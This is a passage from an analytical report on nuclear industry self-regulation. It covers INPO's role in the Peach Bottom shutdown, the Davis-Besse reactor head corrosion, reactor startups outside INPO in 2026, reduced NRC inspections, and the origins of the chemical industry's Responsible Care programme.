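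In December INPO asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation. The company refused until Pate had argued with Austin at length by phone. INPO's representative found about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews, and no written analysis. According to people the company had interviewed, everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights. One crew had laughed as they threw out a company quality inspector.

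### The letter and the departures

Pate wrote to the chairman of the directors' committee on 11 January 1988 and enclosed a copy for every director. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but held headquarters responsible for it. The company had removed or disciplined operators, supervisors and the plant manager, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have suffered any consequences. Pate wrote that hiring one senior nuclear manager from outside, as the company planned, would not be enough. He also asked Everett to give or show the letter to the insurer NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and to the NRC's chairman and two of its senior officials.

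Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote in a covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). Joseph Paquette, who had spent the previous two years at another utility, took over both men's jobs. Corbin McNeill, already on loan from a third utility, became head of nuclear operations. In April Paquette agreed with the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

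The plant stayed shut for another year while the NRC reviewed successive versions of the recovery plan. The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let it restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The NRC also decided to fine 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first penalties on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

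### Who told the NRC?

King and Lenox write that INPO has twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They do not name the plants. If the shutdown was at Peach Bottom, Pate's letter cannot have prompted it, because the NRC received the letter ten months after closing the plant. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) traces the order to information about the operators that the NRC received in March 1987 and then confirmed. Pate's account is consistent with this, since he credits the General Electric engineers.

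INPO may have told the NRC something earlier. When a trade newsletter asked in September 1987 whether INPO had shared information about the plant, its spokeswoman declined to comment. But Pate's chronology of 31 events mentions no such disclosure. It does include a private meeting in November 1986 at which the NRC's chairman and executive director expressed concern to Everett, though Pate attributes this to the NRC's own critical assessment of the plant.

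Trout writes that INPO brought about the dismissals by leaking the letter. That is closer to the order of events, since the managers left soon after the letter reached the NRC. But the NRC got it from the company's president, who sent it under his own name after INPO openly asked the company to hand it over. Somebody may also have leaked it to the press. INPO's request put Everett in a difficult position. The directors had their own copies and knew who else was supposed to get one, so he could hardly have kept the letter to himself.

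### Did peer pressure work?

The timing is good evidence that INPO brought about the managers' removal. Everett and Austin kept their jobs for ten months after the shutdown. Austin resigned 23 days after Pate wrote to the directors, and the company announced Everett's retirement within eight weeks. The industry also supplied the advisory panel and the new head of nuclear operations. The NRC had pressed for changes at headquarters too, and after the September meeting people in the industry wondered whether Zech wanted the top managers to go. But Pate went directly to the directors, who could dismiss the managers, and argued that the managers should be held accountable.

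But INPO had been warning the company for more than two years before the shutdown, and had got little except promises and improvement programmes. The directors who read Pate's letter were in a different position from Everett in 1986. Their plant was closed, at an average cost of about $10 million a month over the two years, and they could not reopen it without the NRC's approval. They also knew that INPO wanted the NRC to read the letter.

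The NRC's milder measures had failed as well. It had issued eight notices of violation at Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, and the company had paid $485,000 in penalties, according to GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. Nine months before the shutdown, in June 1986, one of these penalties came to $200,000. The same month, the NRC criticised the management's defensive attitude, much as INPO had. The company could tolerate criticism from either body and small fines, but not the closure of its plant, which only the NRC could order.

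Even after the shutdown, the managers did not respond adequately until the NRC and other outside organisations had prodded them considerably, according to the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988). INPO could do some of this prodding better than the NRC, because it had years of evaluations to draw on and its panel knew how well-run utilities managed their plants. The NRC found INPO's work useful. In March 1988 it asked for the results of INPO's evaluations before any restart, according to Zech (1988). It also cited INPO's report when it declined to hold wider hearings on what had gone wrong. But Zech described INPO's conclusions as similar to the NRC's, so the NRC might have forced the same changes without INPO, perhaps more slowly.

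Private warnings therefore came first and failed, the NRC then ordered the plant shut, and industry pressure removed the managers only after the shutdown. This is strong evidence against relying on peer pressure alone, at least when a chief executive does not accept the criticism. It is weaker evidence about INPO's harsher sanctions, because INPO hardly used them before the shutdown. Pate's chronology records no approach to the directors until August 1987, when the directors themselves asked for a briefing. The company had authorised INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to the insurer, NEIL, but the chronology records no response from NEIL, even to the grade of 5. INPO could have gone to the directors in January 1986, when it first gave that grade. They might have acted, but with both reactors still in service they would have had much less reason to overrule their chief executive.

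## Did the institute make American reactors safer? The operating record and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom was only one plant, with unusually stubborn managers, so the whole industry's record is a fairer test of INPO. American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1979, but the cause of that improvement is much harder to show than the improvement itself.

### Fewer shutdowns and more electricity

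James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, sums up the improvement as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th" on a slide in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The slide has no labels or dates, but the figures fit three measures the industry has long used, and the earlier values probably date from about 1980.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity used | 63% | 92% |
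| Emergency shutdowns per reactor per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation dose to workers | – | one-sixth of the earlier level |

The share of capacity used is the electricity a plant produces, as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. A plant generates 46% more electricity at 92% than at 63%. A closely related measure, the capability factor, ignores losses that managers cannot control, such as a grid failure. In Ellis's figures, the median capability factor stayed between 90.9% and 92.0% every year from 2007 to 2014. The improvement had therefore levelled off, and little further improvement was possible because reactors have to stop for refuelling.

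An emergency shutdown, or scram, suddenly halts the nuclear reaction when instruments or operators detect a problem. If the zero in the table is a median, as such figures usually are, at least half the reactors had no scrams in a year, but some still did. The dose is the radiation that employees and contractors receive, mostly while repairing and inspecting equipment, so it falls when equipment breaks less often and managers plan the work better. The industry and the NRC also track significant events, meaning mishaps that seriously weaken a plant's defences, but Ellis's summary leaves these out.

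None of these figures directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. The United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). About 100 reactors have run for the 47 years since then, which is roughly 4,700 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of getting through that period without one would be under 1%, so the true risk was probably lower. But the chance would be 39% if the yearly risk were 1 in 5,000, and 91% if it were 1 in 50,000. The accident-free record is therefore only weak evidence for choosing between those last two risks, even though one is ten times the other.

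Scrams and mishaps are useful safety indicators because they are common enough to count, and a plant that has many of them is presumably more likely to have a severe accident. A panel of experts looked at such indicators in the late 1980s, in the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment*. The panel wanted measures that would reveal trouble ten months ahead instead of ten minutes, and complained that the existing ones used only public information.

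### Nobody to compare with the members

INPO's supporters can point to this record, but other changes in the same years may also have contributed to it. The NRC introduced new rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities spent heavily on modifications. Operators gained decades of experience with the same machines. Owners closed some weak plants, which raises the average even if no other plant improves. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices.

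Because every utility joined INPO, researchers cannot separate its effect from these other factors by comparing members with similar plants outside it. The National Academies panel knew of no research on whether the NRC would achieve more safety by writing detailed rules or by leaving more to the industry, and called the gap "a serious omission". It suggested studying individual cases and other countries, and expected the work to take several years.

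Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998. According to Camacho, their results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when it was aimed at safety rather than efficiency. The model can show how inspections and shared lessons might produce the improvement, but any estimate of INPO's effect depends on assumptions about what American utilities would have done after 1979 without it.

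Other countries offer a rough substitute for the missing comparison group. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, compared the reliability of nuclear plants around the world and found that American plants substantially outperformed those in other highly developed economies. They outperformed even plants in countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully, so competition alone cannot explain the American lead. INPO may have contributed, but so may the NRC, or differences in reactor design and in how countries use their plants. Foreign plants are also an imperfect comparison group because the World Association of Nuclear Operators reviews them, much as INPO reviews American plants.

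There is also some evidence that INPO looks at the right things. It surveyed staff at 63 American plants, 97% of those operating, about their plant's safety culture. Plants with better results tended to have fewer unplanned scrams, fewer hours of forced shutdown and fewer adverse findings from NRC inspectors, according to an analysis by Morrow and Barnes that the National Research Council describes. But only 48% of those asked replied, an average of 46 people per plant, and the survey and the performance data covered the same period. Workers who have just been through several breakdowns may well think less of their managers, so the breakdowns could have caused the poor survey results.

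People who know the industry give INPO a good deal of credit. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO made today's safety and reliability possible and that its assessments are far more intrusive than the NRC's. Wolak and Taylor, who looked to nuclear power for lessons about controlling risk in finance, count INPO as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. Even Ellis, who has more reason than most to praise self-regulation, calls it neither perfect nor sufficient. These opinions deserve some weight, particularly Nieh's, since a regulator might be expected to claim the credit. But they don't show how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

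### Did new owners make plants safer?

The effect of the ownership change is easier to study than INPO's, because only half the reactors changed owners. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that stayed with price-regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule for all plants.

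The fears turned out to be wrong, at least on the available measures. After the sales, the new owners' plants had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, as Hausman acknowledges. Davis and Wolfram had earlier found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated their study with more years of data and also found a substantial increase in output.

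The safety result is less secure. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined it after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. A real effect of ownership should not depend so heavily on two years, most of a decade after the typical sale in 2001. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The sales do not seem to have made plants less safe on these measures, but the claim that they made them safer is doubtful.

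The plants in both groups all belonged to INPO, so the comparison cannot measure INPO's effect. Still, if Hausman is right, a stronger profit motive improved safety at plants that INPO had already been inspecting for about two decades, so INPO had left room for improvement. If Lei and Tsai are right, ownership explains little of the fall in emergency shutdowns, leaving more of it to be explained by INPO, the NRC and experience.

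Hausman's explanation for the improvement is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Utilities had felt this loss less when regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million. At that rate, two extra scrams a year would cancel out the $20 million a year that a firm saved by skimping on safety in the invented industry described earlier.

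This makes the operating record weaker evidence that INPO solved the free-rider problem. Scrams and lost output cost a plant's owner money, so a well-informed owner would want to reduce them even if no other utility cared. INPO could still have helped a great deal by teaching utilities how to do it. But its power to police laggards matters most for dangers that an owner can ignore for years without losing money. Hausman likewise warns that the profit motive is inadequate for catastrophic accidents, because owners do not bear their full cost, and that its effect on safety depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants.

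### The hole in the reactor head

Such a danger went unnoticed for about six years at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that in 1977 had a small-scale forerunner of the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains what happened. The reactor sits in a steel vessel with a bolted lid, called the head. Control rods enter through dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the head. The water inside is under about 2,150 pounds per square inch of pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction.

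Over time, the nozzles can crack. Water that leaks through a crack turns to steam and leaves boric acid on top of the head. Dry crystals of the acid do little harm, but a solution can corrode the head's carbon steel at up to about 4 inches a year. Even a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure is enough to cause this. The head at Davis-Besse was 6.63 inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside.

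In early 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down for refuelling and checked the nozzles. Several had cracks. As workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair one of the nozzles, the nozzle tipped over, although more than 6 inches of solid steel should have held it in place. On 5 March they discovered that the acid had made a cavity in the steel. It was about 5 inches long and up to 4 or 5 inches wide, with only about three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel lining left at the bottom, according to an investigation quoted by the National Research Council. The lining had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor, though it was not designed to. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

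Staff had seen plenty of warning signs. In 1998 boric acid attacked the nuts on a valve elsewhere at the plant and dissolved one completely. In 1999 acid deposits clogged the air coolers inside the containment building so quickly that staff at one point had to clean them every 10 to 14 days. The filters on the radiation monitors kept clogging too, and a laboratory found rust in them that autumn. Staff changed the filters, cleaned the coolers and brought in portable air cleaners, but never found out what was rusting. FirstEnergy later admitted that it had recognised all the problems but had seen "no collective significance" in them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

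The best chance to find the corrosion came in April 2000, when the reactor was shut down for refuelling. Inspectors found about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits spilling out from under the structure on top of the head, and so much more on the head itself that their camera got stuck. The colour was a sign that steel was corroding. Workers washed the head with hot water, but somebody removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge, and acid remained near the centre. The company's auditors then praised the engineers for their persistence in cleaning the head thoroughly. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head or the videotapes of it.

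Cost-cutting played a part. FirstEnergy and its predecessors cut the engineering budget by almost 60% between 1991 and 2001, after inflation, and the number of engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. In 1990 the plant's staff proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so that workers could inspect and clean the head properly. Managers cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times. The NRC task force attributed the delay mainly to cost.

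The NRC did little better. Its senior inspector at the plant learned in 2000 that there was acid on the reactor head, but thought the company would deal with it and did not tell a supervisor. In 2001, after severe cracks turned up in the nozzles at another plant of the same make, the NRC asked the operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the spring. The NRC began drafting an order to shut Davis-Besse down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. According to the National Research Council, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant.

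### What INPO had thought of the plant

INPO's evaluations are confidential, so outsiders have only indirect evidence of its opinion of Davis-Besse. In about 1994, after the campaign group Public Citizen had drawn attention to differences between INPO's reports and the NRC's, the NRC compared the two bodies' overall assessments of the plant and found them in "substantial agreement". The NRC rated the plant highly for 1995 to early 1997, and its regional staff continued to see Davis-Besse as a good performer. If INPO still agreed with the NRC, it too thought well of the plant while acid was eating through the reactor head. But this is an inference, because the NRC made its comparison before the corrosion began in about 1996.

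The NRC task force also reported that some "third-party reviews" noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded valve but failed to connect them. It doesn't name the reviewers, who may have included INPO. In any case, INPO would have evaluated the plant about three times between 1996 and 2002, and these visits did not lead FirstEnergy to find or stop the corrosion.

In November 2004 the institute published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which cites Davis-Besse as one of the events behind it. An advisory group from inside and outside the industry helped write it, including a manager from another FirstEnergy plant and a retired head of the NRC's staff. Several of its eight principles seem to address what went wrong at Davis-Besse: staff should investigate anomalies thoroughly and periodically review them together, equipment should stay well within its design limits,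 and managers should beware of relying on a narrow set of performance indicators. The document also encourages the attitude that "it can happen here". But it describes a good safety culture without prescribing how to create one, and managers who already believe they put safety first could agree with all of it.

### When inspectors share the industry's assumptions

Owners of reactors like Davis-Besse had known that this kind of corrosion was possible. In 1993 their owners' group, an association of utilities with the same make of reactor, assessed the danger from leaking nozzles. It predicted that a crack would take at least six years to go through a nozzle, and that the head could then corrode for another six before it fell below the required strength. It expected plants to notice the acid long before that. The NRC agreed, but neither it nor the owners' group checked whether plants were inspecting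 their reactor heads well enough for the argument to hold.

Many engineers thought that the head was so hot that any acid on it would stay dry and harmless. An INPO evaluator on loan from a similar plant would probably have believed this too, and might have criticised the deposits at Davis-Besse as poor housekeeping without suspecting that the head was in danger. Industry experience usually makes peers better inspectors than outsiders, but here it would not have helped and might have made them too relaxed.

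This explains only part of the failure. Davis-Besse also broke rules that its peers accepted. Its own procedure required staff to remove the acid, and it had promised the NRC to repair certain leaks at every refuelling but put some of them off. Most plants of the same make found cracked nozzles in 2001, yet none appeared to be heading for damage like that at Davis-Besse, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Davis-Besse lagged behind its peers, and visitors from better plants should have been well placed to see that. INPO was designed to catch this sort of neglect, so the case counts against INPO even if nobody could have expected its evaluators to know how fast the acid was corroding the reactor.

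Replacing peers with government inspectors would not have solved the problem either, because the NRC's staff mostly shared the industry's assumptions. Some people at the NRC knew about the test results showing rapid corrosion, but most of their colleagues had not heard of them. Inspectors who don't work for the industry may therefore still share its beliefs. It might have helped more to give someone the job of checking the 1993 predictions against new research and conditions at actual plants.

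Good operating figures may even have made the danger harder to see. By cleaning coolers and changing filters, the staff kept the reactor running and avoided the shutdown that would have let them look for the leak. The measured leakage stayed below the legal limit. Because INPO makes smaller visits to plants with good records, it could also miss dangers that those records hide.

Several bodies oversaw Davis-Besse, but they relied on one another's work more than they checked it. The owners' group trusted its members to inspect the reactor head, the NRC trusted the owners' analysis, the NRC's inspector trusted the plant's corrosion programme, and the company's auditors trusted the engineers' paperwork. According to Camacho, Nieh has defended current plans to cut NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, the two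 will be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

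## Reactor startups that have not joined the institute, 2026

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belonged to INPO when the institute wrote its 2025 account. But a startup can now run a test reactor without such a licence. The Department of Energy (DOE) has legal authority to approve research and demonstration reactors, and in August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a pilot programme that uses this authority to test new designs quickly. The goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026).

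### What the nine companies said about INPO

In April 2026 Camacho asked all nine companies in the pilot programme about INPO. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's supplier programme, a looser affiliation than the operating membership that utilities hold. The table gives each company's position in April and what had happened to its reactor by early December.

| Company | Position on INPO in April | Its pilot reactor by early December |
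|---|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier programme | No start reported |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026 | Started by early August |
| Aalo Atomics | Possible, but no commitment | Started on 4 July |
| Deep Fission | Possible, but no commitment | Still at the design stage in August |
| Last Energy | Possible, but no commitment | No start reported |
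| Radiant Industries | Replied without saying whether it would join | Had permission to start, but no fuel loaded |
| Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether it would join | No start reported |
| Antares Nuclear | Did not reply | Started in June |
| Valar Atomics | Did not reply | Started in June |

No company refused outright. Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was "too early" to commit fully to INPO's framework until Aalo knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, which are very small reactors, some of which fit in a shipping container. He also thought that adapting INPO's methods to small reactors raised questions. Meanwhile, Aalo would use best practices from INPO and other sources. But if a company uses INPO's practices without joining, INPO's evaluators don't check whether it follows them.

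INPO had more success with other reactor developers. Its supplier programme included 11 of them, from established firms such as Westinghouse to newer ones such as NuScale and TerraPower. It had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven and begun talking to five more. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that these were most of the front-runners, and that the few developers INPO had not spoken to included some in the pilot programme. In January, Place had said that many of the developers INPO had little contact with were working on microreactors (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

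### Who has started a reactor, and who has joined

Four of the nine companies have since started a reactor. Antares and Valar, which had not answered Camacho, were the first. Aalo followed on the day of the deadline and Oklo about a month later. The Department of Energy had already met its target on 30 June, when a tenth company, Deployable Energy, started a reactor under a related programme (Department of Energy, 2026).

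These reactors are still far from being power stations. The first four, including Deployable's, reached zero-power criticality. John Wagner, director of the Idaho National Laboratory, said Antares's reactor sustained a chain reaction with essentially no measurable energy output, according to Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*. A reactor that has run only this way contains few of the radioactive products that make a serious accident dangerous. Oklo's is a low-power test reactor, which the DOE cleared for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

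The DOE gave Radiant permission to start its Kaleidos reactor on 4 December, and the tests are due to end with at least 150 hours at full power without an operator intervening, according to Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026). Radiant also has an agreement worth up to $750 million to supply the Army with 15 of these reactors. The government wants the first reactor on a domestic military base running by 30 September 2028.

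On 21 July INPO accepted TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates and others, as a full operating member. TerraPower is not in the pilot programme. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the company had started building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming in April, a month after the NRC approved its construction permit. None of the pilot companies appears to have done the same by early December, and Oklo had not announced joining even the supplier programme.

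### Why the old pressures are weaker

The utilities that founded INPO owned reactors, so another company's accident could hurt them. A startup has no such fleet and may also have little money to lose. Antares had raised a little over $140 million by June. Suppose that was all it could lose, and that, like the skimping firm in the invented industry described earlier, it added 0.1 percentage points to its yearly chance of a $5 billion accident. Its expected loss would rise by $140,000 a year, compared with $5 million for an owner able to pay for all the damage. A microreactor accident would probably do much less than $5 billion of damage, but other companies would suffer mainly from public alarm and new rules, which might be out of proportion to the reactor's size.

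In another way, startups are more exposed than utilities to an accident at someone else's plant. After Three Mile Island the NRC stopped issuing licences, which was worst for companies that didn't yet have one. Camacho notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster halted what many had expected to be a revival of nuclear power in America. A startup that needs new licences and investment might not survive another pause. It therefore has good reason to want INPO to inspect other companies, but this doesn't make it more willing to be inspected itself.

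INPO's stronger sanctions mostly depend on the NRC too. Place told Gallier that newcomers who apply for a licence under either of the NRC's established procedures will have to meet the NRC's training rule, to which INPO's accreditation applies. The NRC also requires reactor owners to insure their sites, which gives the threat of losing INPO membership its force. A company testing a reactor under the DOE's authority has no NRC licence for INPO to put at risk. The DOE does its own checks, and spent over three weeks reviewing Radiant's readiness, which included interviewing operators and simulating emergencies. But Place said in January that INPO had not decided on its role in the pilot programme.

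Companies in the pilot programme will normally still need the NRC's approval to sell power commercially. In October the NRC finalised a rule that allows them to support their applications with data from DOE tests, though it will still judge the safety of each commercial project independently. INPO may find it harder to reach reactors on military bases. Place expected the armed forces to hire operators, perhaps including INPO's members, but Radiant itself is due to run the reactor it is building for a Navy base in Indiana.

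Newcomers also have not seen INPO save anyone money. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that startups question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profits, and are more likely than utilities to regard INPO as red tape. They may have a point about the smallest reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power all year generates 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so INPO's average dues of about $1.2 million per reactor would add about 14 cents per megawatt-hour. Radiant's 1-megawatt reactor would generate only 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the same dues would add $137 per megawatt-hour.

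INPO would presumably charge a microreactor's owner far less than this. But sending a full evaluation team to a tiny plant costs about as much as sending one to a large plant. The owner also has less to gain from the team's advice, because a day's shutdown loses 24 megawatt-hours of sales, compared with 24,000 at a large plant. INPO could reduce the cost by evaluating a company with many identical reactors as a single operation.

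The right inspectors would still be hard to find. INPO borrows people who do the same job at another plant, and nobody elsewhere runs a reactor like Antares's, which carries away heat through sodium-filled pipes. Place argues that most of INPO's operating experience still applies, because people make mistakes at any plant and the equipment outside the reactor is often similar. INPO staff also visit a gas-cooled plant in China several times a year, which should help with a gas-cooled design such as Radiant's. But at Davis-Besse, even engineers who knew the design well were wrong about how acid would behave on the reactor head. Evaluators will find it harder to tell which of their assumptions hold for an unfamiliar design.

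Reactor developers also compete for customers and investors, so they may not want another developer's engineers inspecting their plants. INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them so that they can talk at all. It may use its own staff for inspections rather than engineers from other companies, but it would then lose some of the up-to-date experience that borrowed inspectors bring.

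The utilities joined INPO when it required little of them, but a startup joining now would face requirements developed over four decades. INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need and how it might adapt. It could attract more startups by requiring less, but membership would then be weaker evidence that a company is safe.

### Can INPO afford to wait?

Place and Last Energy both expect newcomers to become more involved with INPO as they get closer to operating. Many developers have only paper designs and are years from generating electricity. Some plan to own their plants instead of selling them to utilities, so they need to train operators and are asking INPO for help. Camacho reports that insurers rely heavily on INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

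TerraPower's decision supports this argument. It joined four months after getting its construction permit and about four years before its plant is due to be finished, so a newcomer may join well before it has anything for INPO to evaluate. But TerraPower was already in the supplier programme, and its plant is much closer in size to those INPO is used to. A company that wants to sell 1-megawatt reactors that can run without an operator may decide differently.

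Insurers may also apply less pressure than INPO hopes. INPO's account of Peach Bottom mentions no response from the insurer, even to the lowest grade. An insurer could be stricter with a startup that has no track record, but there is no public evidence yet that any insurer has made INPO membership a condition of cover.

Waiting is a problem because startups are already forming habits. Oklo says its test reactor has given it operating procedures and training programmes for use at its future plants. If INPO first evaluates a company when it opens a commercial plant, it may have to persuade managers to change methods they have used for years and believe in. Everett's resistance at Peach Bottom shows how hard that can be.

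### Fewer inspections by the NRC

While INPO tries to recruit newcomers, the NRC is reducing its inspections of existing plants. The commissioners approved changes to routine inspections on 25 March, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), although Camacho still described the reduction as a plan in April. Together with savings made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, they cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), calls the changes the most substantial revisions since the current system began in 2000.

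The NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each plant. But by 2028 it will stop leading the security drills in which plants practise fighting off an attack, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has defended the changes by pointing to the industry's "high levels" of safety performance. The NRC also says that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little, and that Congress and the president had told it to become more efficient. It makes sense to cut inspections that rarely find anything, but an NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that cybersecurity inspections since 2022 have identified hundreds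 of deficiencies at operating plants. The number doesn't show how serious the deficiencies were, but it is a reason not to rely too much on plants to check themselves.

The cuts apply to today's large water-cooled reactors, whose owners all belong to INPO, so they don't directly reduce the NRC's scrutiny of startups. The risk is that the NRC will be equally trusting when it decides how to oversee microreactors. Nieh defends the cuts by pointing to the safety record that utilities built over decades while INPO was inspecting them. A startup outside INPO has no such record or inspections, so by the same reasoning the NRC should inspect it more closely. That may be difficult, because the NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing.

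The NRC and the startups could also end up waiting for each other. Aalo wants to know what the NRC will require before deciding whether to join INPO. Place says that knowing INPO is working with the industry on a problem gives the NRC confidence. Nieh told Camacho that the NRC was discussing whether newcomers would join INPO. If the NRC designs its oversight assuming they will join, and they don't, nobody will do the work it expected INPO to do.

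A startup that stays out of INPO may be free-riding on the public trust that INPO's members have earned, but it isn't necessarily a laggard, and there is no evidence that the pilot reactors are unsafe. In 1991, GAO found that the NRC left some warnings about faults to INPO. If the NRC still does, a startup that hasn't joined could miss them.

INPO can do little about a company that won't join, since it cannot rank a plant it hasn't evaluated or suspend a company that isn't a member. But the NRC could require newcomers to undergo an equivalent outside evaluation, and insurers could refuse to cover those that don't. The armed forces could also make INPO membership a condition of their reactor contracts, which would apply to companies like Radiant before they have a commercial fleet.

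## Responsible Care, 1989 to 2001: a membership condition without penalties

Between 1989 and 2001, chemical companies in Responsible Care promised to follow its codes and graded themselves once a year. The worst penalty they risked was losing their membership of a trade association, and by 2000 the association had never imposed it. Responsible Care had nothing comparable to the powers of INPO, which can take concerns above a chief executive, make a plant's insurance more expensive and bring a dispute to a regulator that can close the plant.

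### From Canada to the United States

The programme began in Canada. In the early 1980s, the chemical company Dow Canada found that only people living within six kilometres of its plants judged it separately from the rest of the industry, according to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004). The American industry's polls showed much the same. Dow and several other companies decided they had to act together.

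In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it in 1983, after the extent of the contamination became clearer at Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood built on a chemical dump. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a court might enforce it. The Bhopal disaster and a poll showing wide distrust of the industry, both in 1984, led the association to make signing a condition of membership.

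The association then turned the statement into six codes with 152 elements, covering a chemical's life from research to disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each draft six or seven times on average. Members had three years to implement the codes, and their chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to report their progress. From 1994 a team that included a local resident checked each company's compliance. By about 1998 the association had asked one member to leave because it was not meeting the programme's public outreach requirements. Membership still did not guarantee good conduct. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, incurred the largest penalty to date under Canada's federal environmental laws.

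The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and renamed the American Chemistry Council in 2000, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. It had about 180 members, compared with the Canadian association's 70 or so. The American members together produced most of the industry's output, and all of them had to adopt the program or leave.

### What members promised

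The American programme had ten guiding principles. A member promised to respond to the public's concerns, make products that people could use and dispose of safely, give safety and the environment priority in its planning, report hazards promptly, advise customers, run its plants safely, support research, help deal with old waste, work with governments on new laws and share the programme with other companies.

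Six codes turned these principles into more than 100 management practices. One covered community relations and emergency planning. Three covered operations at the plant, namely pollution prevention, employee health and safety, and process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). The other two, on distribution and product stewardship, extended a company's responsibility to what its suppliers, hauliers and customers did with chemicals.

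The codes told companies what to do but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. A company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. A company with the right procedures could report full compliance even if its emissions were rising. INPO's standards instead specify results and leave the methods open, so its inspectors can mark down a badly run reactor even if all its procedures are in order.

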